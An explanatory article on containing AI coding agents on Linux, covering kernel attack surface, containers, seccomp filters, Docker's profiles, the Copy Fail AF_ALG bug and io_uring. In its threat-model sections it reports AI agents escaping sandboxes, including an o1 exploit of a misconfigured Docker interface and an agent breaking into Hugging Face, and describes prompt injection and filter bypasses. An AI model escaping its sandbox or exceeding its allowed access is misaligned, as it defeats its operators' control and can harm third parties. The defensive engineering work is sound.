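# Sandboxing AI agents on Linux: restricting the kernel's attack surface

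## Why an AI agent's code has to be contained, and where the kernel comes in

Sandboxing means running a program under limits that hold whatever the program tries to do. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition, by which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, can use the shell, the computer's command line, to start any installed program and any program it has just written. Often nobody reads the code it writes before it runs. Most servers run Linux. The Linux kernel, the central program that controls the hardware and serves all other programs, is usually handling other work at the same time, such as other customers' jobs or the developer's own files.

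### From a shell command to the kernel

Suppose an agent is investigating a failing test, and its model outputs the command `grep -r timeout src`, which searches the files in the directory `src` for the word "timeout". This output is only text, and it changes nothing on the machine until a separate program, the agent's runtime, finds the command in it and starts a shell to run it. The shell creates a new process (a running program with its own memory) and loads `grep` into it. `grep` opens and reads each file, writes out the matching lines and exits. The runtime adds those lines to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats.

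When one of these programs needs something outside its own memory, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The shell uses `clone` to create the process and `execve` to load `grep`; `grep` then uses `openat`, `read` and `write`, and `exit_group` to finish. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* lists several hundred such calls and describes them as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". Most programs use wrapper functions in the glibc library, which copy the arguments into the right processor registers and return the result. But a program can skip the wrapper and make the call itself, so a safeguard in the library would apply only to programs that use it, while one in the kernel applies to all programs. Pirch and colleagues give the example of `read`, which handles almost every attempt to read stored data. The exception is a file mapped into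 memory, but mapping a file also takes a system call.

The kernel allows or denies a system call based on the attributes of the calling process, mainly its user account. An agent that a developer starts from a terminal runs under the developer's account, and so do the shell and `grep` when the agent runs them. If `grep` tries to open the developer's private SSH key, which is used to log in to other machines, the kernel allows it just as it would for a source file. Containing the agent means changing what the kernel allows for that process and its descendants.

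Developers have also tried to control agents at a higher level, by checking the text of their commands. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a test of denylists, which are lists of commands that a runtime refuses to run. A language model proposed ways around 1,709 real denylists from GitHub, and the test system tried them. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. This is because a rule against the file-printing command `cat` doesn't stop `grep` or a Python script from opening the same file, even though all three send the kernel the same kind of request.

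The other control is to ask the user before each command. Anthropic says users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, the software trade publication InfoQ (2026) reported. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness, but someone who approves nearly everything is a weak defence against the rare harmful request.

### The kernel attack surface

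System calls also expose the kernel to the programs it serves. According to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), Linux has roughly 340 system calls, backed by tens of millions of lines of C. That code runs with full control of the machine, and a process may be able to trigger a bug in it through a system call. The bug might cause a crash, leak kernel memory, or let the process run its own instructions inside the kernel. In that last case, none of the limits on the process hold, because the kernel was enforcing them.

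A process's kernel attack surface is the kernel code that the process can cause to run, and whose bugs it could therefore exploit. *Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring* (Kurmus, Tartler et al., 2013) defines this formally. It represents the kernel as a graph G = (F, C), where F is the set of kernel functions and C is the set of calls between them. A security model specifies a set E of entry functions, which the attacker can call directly, and a set X of barrier functions, which stop the attacker from going further. The attack surface is the part of the graph that can still be reached by following calls from an entry function after the barrier functions are removed.

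One of the two security models fits an agent well. In it, the attacker controls an unprivileged, sandboxed process and tries to get out by attacking the kernel directly. The set of entry functions, E, contains all the system calls. The set of barrier functions, X, includes the functions that check for capabilities, the separate privileges into which Linux divides the power of root (the administrator's account). A measure of the attack surface must not rise when there are fewer entry functions or more barriers (E′ ⊆ E and X′ ⊇ X). The simplest such measure adds up the lines of code in all reachable functions.

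Kurmus and colleagues then built kernels for a web server and a file-sharing workstation, leaving out the features each did not need, which reduced the attack surface by about 50% to 85%. A later paper, *Quantifiable Run-Time Kernel Attack Surface Reduction* (2014), found that up to 90% of kernel functions are unnecessary for the system calls of a typical network server program. Both results come from workloads that change little. A coding agent compiles, installs and tests whatever the project requires, so its operator cannot record typical use and disable everything else. The reduction for an agent is therefore likely to be smaller.

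Size is also only a rough guide to danger. Kurmus and colleagues point to CVE-2010-3904 (a CVE number is the public identifier of a disclosed vulnerability), which allowed arbitrary reading and writing of kernel memory through a rarely used type of network socket. Developers mostly fix what users report, so faults last longest in rarely used features, which attackers can target directly.

### Namespaces, cgroups and containers

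The most common sandbox for an agent is a container, which combines two kernel features. The first is the namespace, which "wraps a global system resource in an abstraction" (*namespaces(7)*), so that the processes inside appear to have that resource to themselves. Linux has eight types of namespace, which cover process IDs, mount points (which determine the files a process can see), network devices and ports, user and group IDs, the hostname, channels for communication between processes, system clocks, and the root directory of the cgroup tree. If the `grep` in the example runs in a mount namespace that holds only the project and some system programs, the path to the SSH key does not exist there. Similarly, a network namespace with no outside route cuts off the internet.

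A cgroup, short for control group, is a set of processes whose use of resources the kernel limits and monitors. The manual page *CGROUPS(7)* lists controllers for memory, processor time and the number of processes, among others. An operator can use these to keep a runaway test suite from taking down the machine. A cgroup does nothing to stop an escape, because the processes in it can still make the same system calls.

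The *Application Container Security Guide* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines containers as operating system virtualization combined with the packaging of application software. A program such as Docker unpacks a set of files, has the kernel create the namespaces and the cgroup, and starts the first process inside them. The resulting container is a group of host processes with a restricted view, and it has no kernel of its own. When one of its processes opens a file or sends a packet, the host kernel does the work, using the same code and internal data structures that it uses for everything else on the machine. A bug in the kernel's packet parsing, for instance, affects every container on the host. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) concludes that an ordinary container is too weak for agents that run generated code, because a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape.

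Code can escape a container without a kernel bug. In CVE-2024-21626, runc, the program that sets up most containers, left open a reference to a directory on the host. A crafted container could use that reference to reach the host's files even though its mount namespace was intact.

### An attacker who starts inside

Security engineers usually ask how an attacker could get to run code on a machine, but an AI agent's operator gives it a shell on purpose. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) bases its threat model on this point. The agent has a shell in a Linux container, usually with root privileges inside it, and a network connection. It succeeds in crossing the boundary between container and host if it reads a file on the host that lies outside the container's namespaces. The paper excludes attacks through hardware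 side channels and attacks on the people running the test. In this setting, current models do break out of containers with known weaknesses, at rates that depend heavily on the weakness.

An agent may run hostile commands for several reasons. One is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, an issue report or a source file, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Pirch and colleagues think it infeasible to make models resistant to such manipulation in the foreseeable future, so they treat the model as a wholly untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a user who might fall for a phishing email.

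A malicious software package can do harm without deceiving the model, because an agent that installs a package or runs a build executes strangers' code under its own account. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists harmful dependencies and compromised build scripts among the threats that the tool's sandbox limits. Models also invent package names, and an attacker can publish malware under such a name for an agent to install. Extensions for agents carry the same risk. Pirch and colleagues cite a February 2026 report by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal of hundreds of malicious third-party "skills", which are add-ons that teach an agent new tasks.

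The remaining source is the agent's own pursuit of its goal, which needs no outside attacker. Anthropic reports that its Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task. Marchand and colleagues recount an earlier case in which OpenAI's model o1, during a hacking exercise, found a misconfigured Docker interface on the machine running the test and used it to start containers and read protected files. Milder versions are common. Rashidi cites measurements in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts. In 2026, AI laboratories' own agents reached real outside systems. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) cites a case in which an OpenAI agent system exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to escape its sandbox, reach the internet and break into the AI company Hugging Face.

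Why an agent misbehaves hardly matters for the design of a sandbox. Prasakis's threat model explicitly treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, whatever turned it hostile. For agents on a developer's own laptop, shayon.dev instead assumes an agent that is "mostly helpful but occasionally careless or confused" and treats kernel exploits as irrelevant. That is reasonable for the unrequested actions in Rashidi's survey, but it fits prompt injection and malicious packages less well, since both reach laptops as easily as servers and put a deliberate attacker behind the agent's commands.

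### Misuse of access and attacks on the kernel

A hostile process can do harm in two ways. It can misuse access it has been given, for example by reading a password file that its account may read and sending the contents to a stranger. Or it can exploit a kernel bug to gain access it was not given. CVE-2026-21852, a flaw in Claude Code that Anthropic has since patched, is an example of the first. It let a malicious repository send out the user's data, including Anthropic API keys (the credentials for a paid account), before the user had confirmed that the repository was trustworthy. Under its rules, the kernel correctly allowed every system call involved.

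Kernel restrictions defend against attacks on the kernel, but they only partly prevent misuse. They can hide files from a process or cut it off from the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that restricts both the filesystem and the network, so that a compromised agent can neither read the SSH keys nor send them anywhere. But an agent with no files and no network is of little use for programming. Once the operator lets it read a repository and contact a server, the kernel cannot distinguish a legitimate upload from a theft, because both use the same system calls with different data. Preventing theft then depends on proxies that allow only certain domains and on keeping credentials out of the sandbox. shayon.dev notes that even under the strongest isolation, an agent can still send out every secret it can read over an ordinary web connection.

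### Where the boundary lies

Prasakis sorts isolation methods by where the security boundary lies. The table follows his three classes and adds gVisor, a sandbox that handles a program's system calls with a kernel written as an ordinary user-space program. gVisor belongs in the bottom row even though it does not depend on a virtual machine.

| Place of the boundary | Examples | What the agent's code can call |
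|---|---|---|
| Inside the shared host kernel | Containers, bubblewrap, Landlock | The host kernel, except where a restriction refuses |
| Inside a language runtime | WebAssembly, the Java virtual machine | Only the functions that the runtime provides |
| At a separate kernel | gVisor, microVMs such as Firecracker | A second kernel, which has a narrower connection to the host |

With a language runtime such as WebAssembly, a program can't make system calls and can only call functions that its host supplies. Some agents run single tools this way, including IronClaw, one of the agents that Pirch and colleagues tested. But a coding agent needs compilers, version control and a shell, which are ordinary Linux programs that expect a Linux kernel, so most of its work requires one of the other two strategies.

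One approach is to expose less of the shared kernel. In the terms of Kurmus and colleagues, an operator can remove entry functions by refusing certain system calls, or make the process fail the checks at the barriers by taking away its capabilities. This adds little overhead and works with existing programs. But every call the operator still allows runs in the host kernel, so the agent can still reach bugs in the code behind those calls.

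The other strategy puts a second kernel between the agent and the host. The complex code that handles files, network connections and memory then runs inside the sandbox, and the host provides only simpler operations, such as reading and writing blocks of a virtual disk. An agent that exploits a bug in the second kernel gains control of that kernel, but needs another bug in the layer beneath it to reach the host.

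Large cloud providers typically choose the second kernel, according to Marchand and colleagues, while much open-source and local agent tooling relies on standard Docker containers for speed and compatibility. In a survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the people who used coding agents ran them in any sandbox, though he had only 68 such respondents, recruited largely through his own contacts, and calls the result anecdotal. The two strategies can also be combined. The hardened configuration in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* runs agent code on gVisor or in a lightweight virtual machine, and also removes every capability and forbids the root account inside that environment.

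## Seccomp: refusing system calls

The most direct way to expose less of the host kernel is to have it refuse some system calls. Linux does this with seccomp (short for "secure computing"). In seccomp's original strict mode, a thread may use only `read`, `write`, `_exit` and `sigreturn` (which ends the handling of a signal), and the kernel kills it if it tries anything else. Strict mode is enough for a program that does arithmetic on data from a pipe, but it would prevent a shell from starting `grep`. Agent sandboxes use the later filter mode, in which the kernel runs a small program, the seccomp filter, on each system call and handles the call according to the result.

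### How a filter decides

When `grep` calls `openat`, the kernel runs the filter before any of the code that opens files. The filter's only input is a short record, described in Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, that contains the system call number, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six arguments as 64-bit values. The program passes the file's name to `openat` as a pointer, which is the address in memory where the name begins, so the filter receives only that address and cannot determine which file the name refers to.

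Filters use classic BPF (Berkeley Packet Filter), a small instruction set originally designed for selecting network packets. A filter can load four bytes of the record, compare them with a constant, jump forward and return a value. It can have at most 4,096 instructions, and none of them can read the process's memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* presents this memory restriction as protection against a race common in other tools that intercept system calls. Such a tool might read a file name from the process's memory and approve it, but another thread could replace the name before the kernel reads it. A seccomp filter avoids this race because it checks only the values in the record.

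The value that the filter returns decides what happens to the call. There are eight possible verdicts, here from strictest to most lenient:

| Verdict | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| KILL_PROCESS | Ends the whole process |
| KILL_THREAD | Ends only the thread that made the call, which can leave the rest of the process in a corrupt state |
| TRAP | Skips the call and sends the thread a signal, which the program can handle |
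| ERRNO | Skips the call and returns an error number chosen by the filter |
| USER_NOTIF | Holds the call and notifies a supervising process |
| TRACE | Notifies a debugger attached through ptrace; without one, the call fails |
| LOG | Runs the call and records it |
| ALLOW | Runs the call |

Container profiles mostly refuse calls with ERRNO, because the program survives and can report the failure or try something else.

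A filter also has to check the architecture before the call number, because an x86-64 processor accepts system calls by both a 64-bit convention and an older 32-bit one, and the two number their calls differently. The kernel documentation lists a missing architecture check as the biggest pitfall in writing filters. A third convention, x32, shares the 64-bit architecture code and marks its calls with an extra bit in the number, so a filter that refuses `ptrace` only by its ordinary number misses the x32 version. For reasons like this, the Linux man-pages strongly recommend an allowlist, which refuses any number the author did not foresee.

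### Inheritance, stacking and no_new_privs

Child processes inherit the filter, and it stays in force when a process loads a new program with `execve`. This suits an agent well, because a filter attached to its shell also covers `grep`, the compiler, and any script the build system starts.

A process can add more filters if its existing ones allow the call that installs them. The kernel runs all of them, newest first, and applies the strictest result. Adding a filter therefore cannot give a process more access, so an agent gains nothing by installing a permissive one. Each extra filter slows every system call slightly, and the filters on one thread may not exceed 32,768 instructions in total.

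Because filters are inherited across `execve`, a malicious user could use one to attack a program that runs with more privileges than the user has. Some programs, such as `sudo`, are marked set-user-ID, so they run as root whoever starts them. Such a program often gives up its root privileges by calling `setuid` before it does anything risky. The manual page describes how a user could install a filter that skips `setuid` but returns 0, the code for success, and then start the program. The program would treat the call as successful and continue running as root.

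To prevent this, the kernel accepts a filter only from a thread that has the CAP_SYS_ADMIN capability in its user namespace or has set the no_new_privs flag. The flag stops a process and its descendants from gaining privileges by running another program, so a set-user-ID program runs with only the rights of the user who started it. This also protects an agent's sandbox against flaws in set-user-ID programs that are unrelated to filters. A container engine running as root has CAP_SYS_ADMIN and can install filters without the flag, so a process with a filter may not have the flag set.

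### Docker's default profile

Docker attaches a seccomp filter to each container unless the operator turns it off. According to Docker's documentation, the default profile is an allowlist. It permits the listed calls, some of them only with particular arguments, and refuses all others with an error that the program sees as "permission denied". The documentation says that the profile disables around 44 of more than 300 calls and is "moderately protective". The figure of 44 is rough, because the same page has a table of significant refusals with 55 entries, a few of which Docker refuses only in part.

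Docker refuses these calls for different reasons. `add_key` stores a secret in the kernel keyring, which has no namespace of its own, so containers would share it with the host. `open_by_handle_at` opens a file by an internal identifier instead of a path, and it caused an old container breakout. `perf_event_open` serves profiling tools and could leak a lot of information about the host. `kexec_load` loads a new kernel for the machine to run later. `personality` can make Linux imitate other Unix systems. Docker does not consider it inherently dangerous, but regards the code behind it as poorly tested and likely to contain vulnerabilities. Kurmus and colleagues raised the same concern about rarely used features. The profile still lets programs use a few of its settings. Docker also refuses the three io_uring calls and, on kernels before 4.8, `ptrace`.

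Some of these refusals duplicate a check that the kernel makes anyway. For example, `kexec_load` also requires the capability CAP_SYS_BOOT. The filter still helps because it refuses the call before the kernel runs any of the code leading up to that check, so a process cannot reach a bug in that code.

Since Docker 1.12, the profile has also depended on the container's capabilities, so granting a capability also allows the system calls that go with it. In versions 1.10 and 1.11 the profile was the same for every container, and the filter refused `ptrace` even when an operator had granted the capability for tracing other processes. In *Align default seccomp profile with selected capabilities*, a change to Docker's code, Cormack expected such users to switch the filter off altogether.

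The default profile of containerd, which manages containers for Docker and many Kubernetes clusters, uses the same design. Granting a container CAP_SYS_BOOT allows one more call, `reboot`, while granting CAP_SYS_ADMIN allows 23 more, including `mount`, `bpf` and `unshare`, which creates namespaces. An operator who grants CAP_SYS_ADMIN to make a tool work therefore also weakens the filter. Cormack advises against granting it because it gives a container full access to the host.

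### Calls newer than the filter

An allowlist also refuses system calls added to Linux after the list was written, and the error code it returns for them can determine whether programs keep working. EPERM means that the caller lacks permission, while ENOSYS means that the kernel has no such call. C libraries such as glibc often try the newest call for a task and fall back to an older one if they get ENOSYS. If they get EPERM, they report failure without trying the older call, which would have worked.

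This has broken ordinary tools. In one of Docker's own package builds, `tar` could not set a file's permissions inside a Fedora 40 container running on an older Debian host. The library it used had tried a new system call, `fchmodat2`, and the filter returned EPERM. A coding agent in that position would see a puzzling permission error on a file it owns.

The runc maintainers discussed a remedy in *seccomp filter should return ENOSYS for unknown syscalls*. One participant preferred to drop the allowlist and refuse only calls known to be harmful, even though this would allow new calls by default. Others replied that the filter should still refuse unknown calls but with a different error code, since a filter that returns ENOSYS in effect imitates an older kernel, which programs can already handle. The proposal was for each profile to record the highest call number its author knew, so that the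 filter could return ENOSYS for anything above it and EPERM for calls the author had considered and refused. runc adopted a rough version that uses the highest-numbered call in the profile as the boundary.

Docker and containerd also deliberately return ENOSYS for one known call, `clone3`. The older `clone` takes its options in a register, which the filter can check, and containerd's profile allows the call only if the seven option bits that request new namespaces are all zero. `clone3` takes the same options through a pointer to memory, which the filter cannot read. If the filter allowed `clone3`, a container could request any namespace, and if it returned EPERM, programs would fail to start threads or processes. Gravi and Berrangé therefore had Docker's profile return ENOSYS, so that the C library falls back to `clone`.

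No error code works in every case. Linux 6.11 introduced `uretprobe`, a system call that speeds up one of the kernel's tracing features by up to about 30% and that programs do not make themselves. Docker's profile did not list it, and LWN, a Linux development news site, reported that containers on the new kernels crashed. containerd's profile now allows the call.

### Refusing AF_ALG after Copy Fail

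The Copy Fail vulnerability (CVE-2026-31431), which researchers disclosed on 29 April 2026, illustrates the limits of a filter. A program creates a network connection or similar channel with the call `socket`, whose first argument, the address family, is a number that identifies the kind of channel. The family AF_ALG gives ordinary programs access to the kernel's own encryption code, and the bug was in a part of that code called `algif_aead`. According to Docker (2026), any unprivileged user who could create an AF_ALG socket could write to the page cache, the kernel's in-memory copy of file contents. This allowed a local privilege escalation. Since all containers on a host share the page cache, a process in one container could also change files as the host and the other containers saw them.

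The *Mitigation Guide* traces the bug to an optimization from 2017 and lists every mainline kernel from version 4.14 to April 2026 as affected. The exploit became public before many Linux distributions had a fix, and four weeks later Docker still listed Ubuntu as unpatched. Until a fix arrived, the only protection was to keep processes from reaching the vulnerable code.

A filter for this purpose needs only ten instructions on an x86-64 machine. In words, they are:

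```
0  load the architecture code
1  if it is not x86-64, go to 9
2  load the system call number
3  if it has the x32 bit, go to 9
4  if it is not 41 (socket), go to 8
5  load the lower half of the first argument
6  if it is not 38 (AF_ALG), go to 8
7  return ERRNO (permission denied)
8  return ALLOW
9  return KILL_PROCESS
```

When `grep` calls `openat`, the call passes the first two checks, and the filter jumps to instruction 8, which allows the call, because its number is not 41. When a program opens an internet connection, its `socket` call gets as far as instruction 6 and is allowed because the family is not 38. Only a request for an AF_ALG socket reaches instruction 7, which refuses it. The filter loads half of the argument because `socket` takes the family as a 32-bit number and ignores the rest of the register. To keep the example short, the listing refuses only AF_ALG sockets and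 allows everything else, whereas Docker's profile includes the same condition in an allowlist.

Besides guarding against confusion over call numbers, instruction 1 matters because the 32-bit convention lets a program create sockets through an older call, `socketcall`, which combines `socket`, `bind`, `connect` and others under one number. Its first argument selects the operation, and its second is a pointer to an array in memory that holds the real arguments, including the address family. A filter can see that a program wants to create a socket, but it cannot follow the pointer to tell an AF_ALG socket from an ordinary internet connection, so it has to allow both or refuse both.

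The example filter avoids the problem by killing any process that uses the 32-bit convention, which rules out 32-bit programs. Docker's default profile allows them. This matters even in containers without old software, because a 64-bit program can also make calls by the 32-bit convention.

Docker's developers once blocked a group of obsolete socket families, but Cormack withdrew the change in *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"* because programs could bypass the block through `socketcall`. He advised users who needed the restriction to write a profile that blocks all 32-bit calls.

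Copy Fail was more serious, so Docker Engine 29.4.2 refused all `socketcall` calls, as well as `socket` calls that requested AF_ALG. The developers assumed that most modern 32-bit programs would use the direct `socket` call, available to them since Linux 4.3. But older versions of glibc use `socketcall` for all network operations on 32-bit x86, and so does every program the Go compiler builds for that platform. The game tool SteamCMD and Wine, which runs Windows programs, also depend on it. Programs that relied on `socketcall` lost their network connections inside containers.

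Version 29.4.3 allowed `socketcall` again and moved the AF_ALG rule to Linux security modules, which are sets of access rules that the kernel checks at points inside its code. One check runs whenever the kernel creates a socket, whichever system call requested it. By then the kernel has fetched the arguments from memory, so the rule can refuse AF_ALG without blocking other sockets. Docker added the rule to its profile for AppArmor, the module used by Ubuntu and Debian, and wrote a policy for SELinux, which Fedora and Red Hat use. The SELinux policy takes effect only if the Docker daemon runs with SELinux support enabled. On a host with neither module, the filter still blocks the direct call, but a process can still create an AF_ALG socket through `socketcall`.

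Operators have to check a host's version and settings to know what it blocks. Docker's documentation lists `socketcall` as denied, which is true of version 29.4.2 but not of the next release. A February 2026 copy of containerd's profile, from before the disclosure, allows `socketcall` and refuses only one socket family, AF_VSOCK, which virtual machines and their hosts use to communicate.

### Handing a call to a supervisor

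Since version 5.0, Linux has offered a partial way around the pointer problem, called user notification. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes the procedure:

1. The filter returns USER_NOTIF, and the kernel suspends the calling thread, the target, before running the call.
2. A supervisor, which is an ordinary process that may run outside the sandbox, receives the same record as the filter, together with the target's thread ID and an identifier for the request.
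3. If it has sufficient privileges, the supervisor opens the target's memory and reads the data behind the pointers.
4. It can carry out the operation on the target's behalf and send back a result, which the target receives as if its own call had run.

The manual page's example is a container that needs to mount a filesystem but lacks the capability. A more privileged supervisor can inspect the request and mount the filesystem. Since Linux 5.9, the supervisor can also open a file or socket and add it directly to the target's open files.

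The supervisor has to guard against two races. In the first, the target dies while the supervisor is working, and the kernel gives its thread ID to a new, unrelated process. The supervisor would then read the wrong process's memory. It avoids this by opening the memory, then checking with the kernel that the request is still valid.

The second arises when a supervisor replies that the kernel should run the original call. The kernel then reads the arguments from the target's memory again, and another of the target's threads may have replaced them since the supervisor approved them. BPF filters avoid this race by never following pointers. The manual page, *seccomp_unotify.2*, therefore states that the mechanism is "explicitly not intended" for implementing security policy. Brauner, Cook and Kerrisk added this warning after Jann Horn of Google reported the problem.

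The second race does no harm if the supervisor copies the arguments into its own memory, checks the copy and uses it to perform the operation itself. Such a supervisor could in principle distinguish AF_ALG from other families inside `socketcall`. However, each intercepted call needs a round trip to another process, and the supervisor handles the agent's requests with privileges the agent lacks, so a bug in the supervisor could let the agent escape the sandbox. A signal can also interrupt the target while the supervisor is halfway through mounting a filesystem. The kernel has an option that makes the target ignore all but fatal signals once the supervisor has received the request.

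### What a filter leaves open

The kernel documentation states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." Filtering reduces the kernel's attack surface, but a sandbox also needs other controls, if only because filters cannot follow pointers. A filter can forbid `openat` or `connect`, but it cannot let `grep` read the project while keeping it from the SSH key, or let a process contact only one server, because file names and network addresses are passed as pointers.

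A filter also applies to the system calls that reach the kernel, which are not always the ones a programmer would expect. When a program uses the library function `fork`, glibc calls `clone`, and since glibc 2.26 its `open` function has called `openat`. A library update could therefore stop a rule against `open` from working. On many processor architectures, a program can handle a few calls, such as the one that reads the clock, without entering the kernel, and a filter then has no effect.

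The larger limit is that programs need most of what the kernel offers. A coding agent must read files, start processes, allocate memory and open network connections. containerd's profile allows several hundred calls, many with no condition on their arguments. One of these is `ioctl`, which programs use to send device-specific commands to drivers, so it reaches many parts of the kernel.

The Copy Fail bug entered the kernel in 2017, and Docker's profile allowed the AF_ALG sockets that expose it until researchers disclosed the bug in 2026. The filter gave no protection against it during those years. Once the bug was known, operators could block it quickly by updating Docker, which requires restarting only the Docker service. A kernel fix requires a reboot, and the distribution must release the new kernel first. If an agent finds and exploits an unknown bug in an allowed call, the operator has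 no chance to update the filter beforehand.

### Fitting the filter to one program

Docker's profile has to suit almost any container, so it refuses few calls. A filter for a single program can be much stricter. To build one, a developer can start with the LOG verdict, under which the kernel runs each call and records it. After the program has gone through its normal work, the developer turns the logged calls into an allowlist.

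This method misses any system call that the program didn't make while the developer was recording. According to the manual page, filters can cause bugs in rarely used parts of a program, where testing may not find them. For example, an error handler that runs once a year might need a call that no test triggered, and the filter could kill the process while it is trying to recover.

An agent's changing workload makes the problem worse. A list recorded during work on a Python project might not cover a Rust compiler, a database server that the tests start, or a debugger. The agent may then spend effort getting around the errors, or a user may switch the filter off, as Cormack feared Docker's users would.

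Because seccomp filters stack, the agent's runtime can put a broad filter on the shell and add a narrower one just before it starts a tool whose required system calls it knows, such as a file search or a code formatter. The tool can then make fewer calls than the shell, and it cannot regain the blocked ones. The runtime cannot do this for programs the agent has just written, because it has no earlier run from which to learn which calls they need.

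## io_uring: why it was switched off, and how it can now be filtered

Linux introduced io_uring in 2019 to speed up input and output. A program that reads many small files through ordinary system calls has to enter the kernel at least once per read, which takes time. With io_uring, it writes its requests into memory shared with the kernel and can submit a whole batch with one call. Seccomp filters can't inspect the individual requests, and io_uring's complex code had many exploitable bugs, so for years the usual response was to switch it off. Since Linux 7.0, the kernel can also filter the requests one by one.

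### Submission and completion rings

A ring is a queue of fixed size in which the last slot leads back to the first. io_uring uses one ring for requests and another for results:

1. The program calls `io_uring_setup`, and the kernel creates the two rings. The program maps them into its own memory, so both it and the kernel can read and write them.
2. For each request, the program fills in a submission entry. This holds an opcode (the number of an operation, such as opening a file or creating a socket), the operation's arguments and a label that the program chooses.
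3. The program calls `io_uring_enter` to tell the kernel how many entries are waiting. In one mode, a kernel thread watches the submission ring, so the program can usually skip even this call.
4. The kernel carries out the operations, which may finish in a different order, and writes an entry with the result and the label into the completion ring.
5. The program reads the results from shared memory and uses the labels to match them to its requests.

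A third call, `io_uring_register`, prepares resources such as buffers that the program will use repeatedly, and changes a ring's settings.

When `grep` opens a file normally, a seccomp filter receives the system call number for `openat` and its arguments. If `grep` used io_uring instead, the filter would receive only the number for `io_uring_enter`, a reference to the ring, a count of entries and a few options. The request to open the file would be in shared memory, which a seccomp filter cannot read. If a kernel thread were polling the ring, `grep` might open the file without making a system call for the filter to check.

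Programs can use io_uring to bypass seccomp rules that operators rely on. For example, Docker's seccomp rule against AF_ALG sockets, added after Copy Fail, checks the address family in the arguments of `socket`. If a container allowed io_uring, a program could put the same address family into a queued request, and the rule would not apply. The kernel's other checks would still apply, so a queued request could not open a file that the process's account is not allowed to read, and Docker's AppArmor rule would still refuse the socket.

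Jens Axboe, who created and maintains io_uring, acknowledged the gap in a message to kernel developers, *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions* (Axboe, 2026). He wrote that tools that depend on filtering system calls, such as Docker, could do little except disable io_uring entirely.

In July 2020, Docker's default profile did not yet block io_uring, according to a reader's comment on LWN's *Operations restrictions for io_uring* (2020). Another reader wrote that both Docker and the container manager LXD allowed it, and that this might need another look as io_uring gained features.

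### Google's exploit figures

The strongest public evidence against io_uring came from a reward programme. From 2020, Google paid researchers who could exploit the Linux kernel as used in Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), its service for running containers. It raised the maximum reward from $50,000 in 2021 to about $133,000 in August 2022. In June 2023, Google reported in *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring* (Koczka, 2023) that 60% of the submissions in the preceding year had exploited io_uring. It had paid out $1.8 million since the programme began, about $1 million of it for io_uring exploits.

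In 2022, Google had also introduced experimental mitigations, kernel changes that interfere with the most common exploitation techniques. Every submission that got past them used an io_uring vulnerability.

These figures show where skilled people succeeded when they were paid to look, not io_uring's share of all kernel bugs or of real attacks. Researchers tend to look where others have already found bugs, and the share of money also reflects the rise in rewards. The figures are still relevant to an agent's operator, who worries about the same kind of attacker, one who already runs code on the machine and picks the easiest route into the kernel.

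According to Google, io_uring's developers responded promptly to security reports. It still considered io_uring "safe only for use by trusted components", because the code was fairly new, still changing, and gave attackers strong building blocks for an exploit. In June 2023, its products stood as follows:

- **ChromeOS:** Google had disabled io_uring while it explored new ways to sandbox it.
- **Android:** a seccomp filter kept apps from reaching io_uring. Google planned to use SELinux in future releases to restrict it to a few system processes.
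- **GKE Autopilot**, in which Google manages the machines that run a customer's containers: Google was investigating whether to disable io_uring by default.
- **Google's production servers:** Google had disabled io_uring.

Google then moved its kernel rewards to a new programme, kernelCTF. The programme's rules, in a version from the time of the Linux 6.1 kernel, describe a test machine on which Google had disabled io_uring. On 13 December 2024, Google temporarily switched io_uring back on to find out whether the code had improved, and offered to accept up to five submissions by 26 February 2025. *The io_uring Promotion in kernelCTF And Two Vulnerabilities Analysis* (u1f383, 2025) reports three vulnerabilities in total.

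u1f383 concluded that io_uring had become a much harder target. That is plausible, since the researchers did not use up the five places. But three vulnerabilities in 75 days is still a lot for code that a hostile program can reach, and an attacker needs only one.

### The io_uring_disabled setting

An operator can use a seccomp filter to block a container from using io_uring, but many programs run without one. In June 2023, Rizzo (2023), in *[PATCH v3 0/1] Add a sysctl to disable io_uring system-wide*, proposed a sysctl to disable io_uring on the whole machine. A sysctl is a kernel setting that root can change without installing a new kernel or rebooting.

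Rizzo's middle level restricted io_uring to processes with CAP_SYS_ADMIN, one of the most powerful capabilities. Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer, objected that this could lead administrators to give services unnecessary privileges just to let them use io_uring. He suggested tying the permission to a user group instead. Axboe had already accepted the patch but dropped it until the developers could agree on a scheme. Moyer and Rizzo (2023), in *[PATCH v4] io_uring*, then added the group, and the setting became part of Linux 6.6.

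| Value of `io_uring_disabled` | Who can create a ring |
|---|---|
| 0 (the kernel's default) | Any process |
| 1 | Processes in the group named by `io_uring_group`; if no group is set, only processes with CAP_SYS_ADMIN |
| 2 | No process, including root's |

For example, an operator can choose value 1 and add a database's account to the group but not the agent's. In Moyer and Rizzo's code, the kernel interprets the group number as the host does and checks for CAP_SYS_ADMIN on the host, so an agent that is root only inside its own user namespace fails the check. In that version of the patch, even the host's root had to belong to the group once the operator had set one.

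The setting only stops processes from creating new rings. A process that already has a ring can keep using it, so an operator who changes the value because of a newly disclosed bug also has to restart programs that were using io_uring. The setting applies to the whole machine, whereas a seccomp filter can block io_uring in one container and allow it in another.

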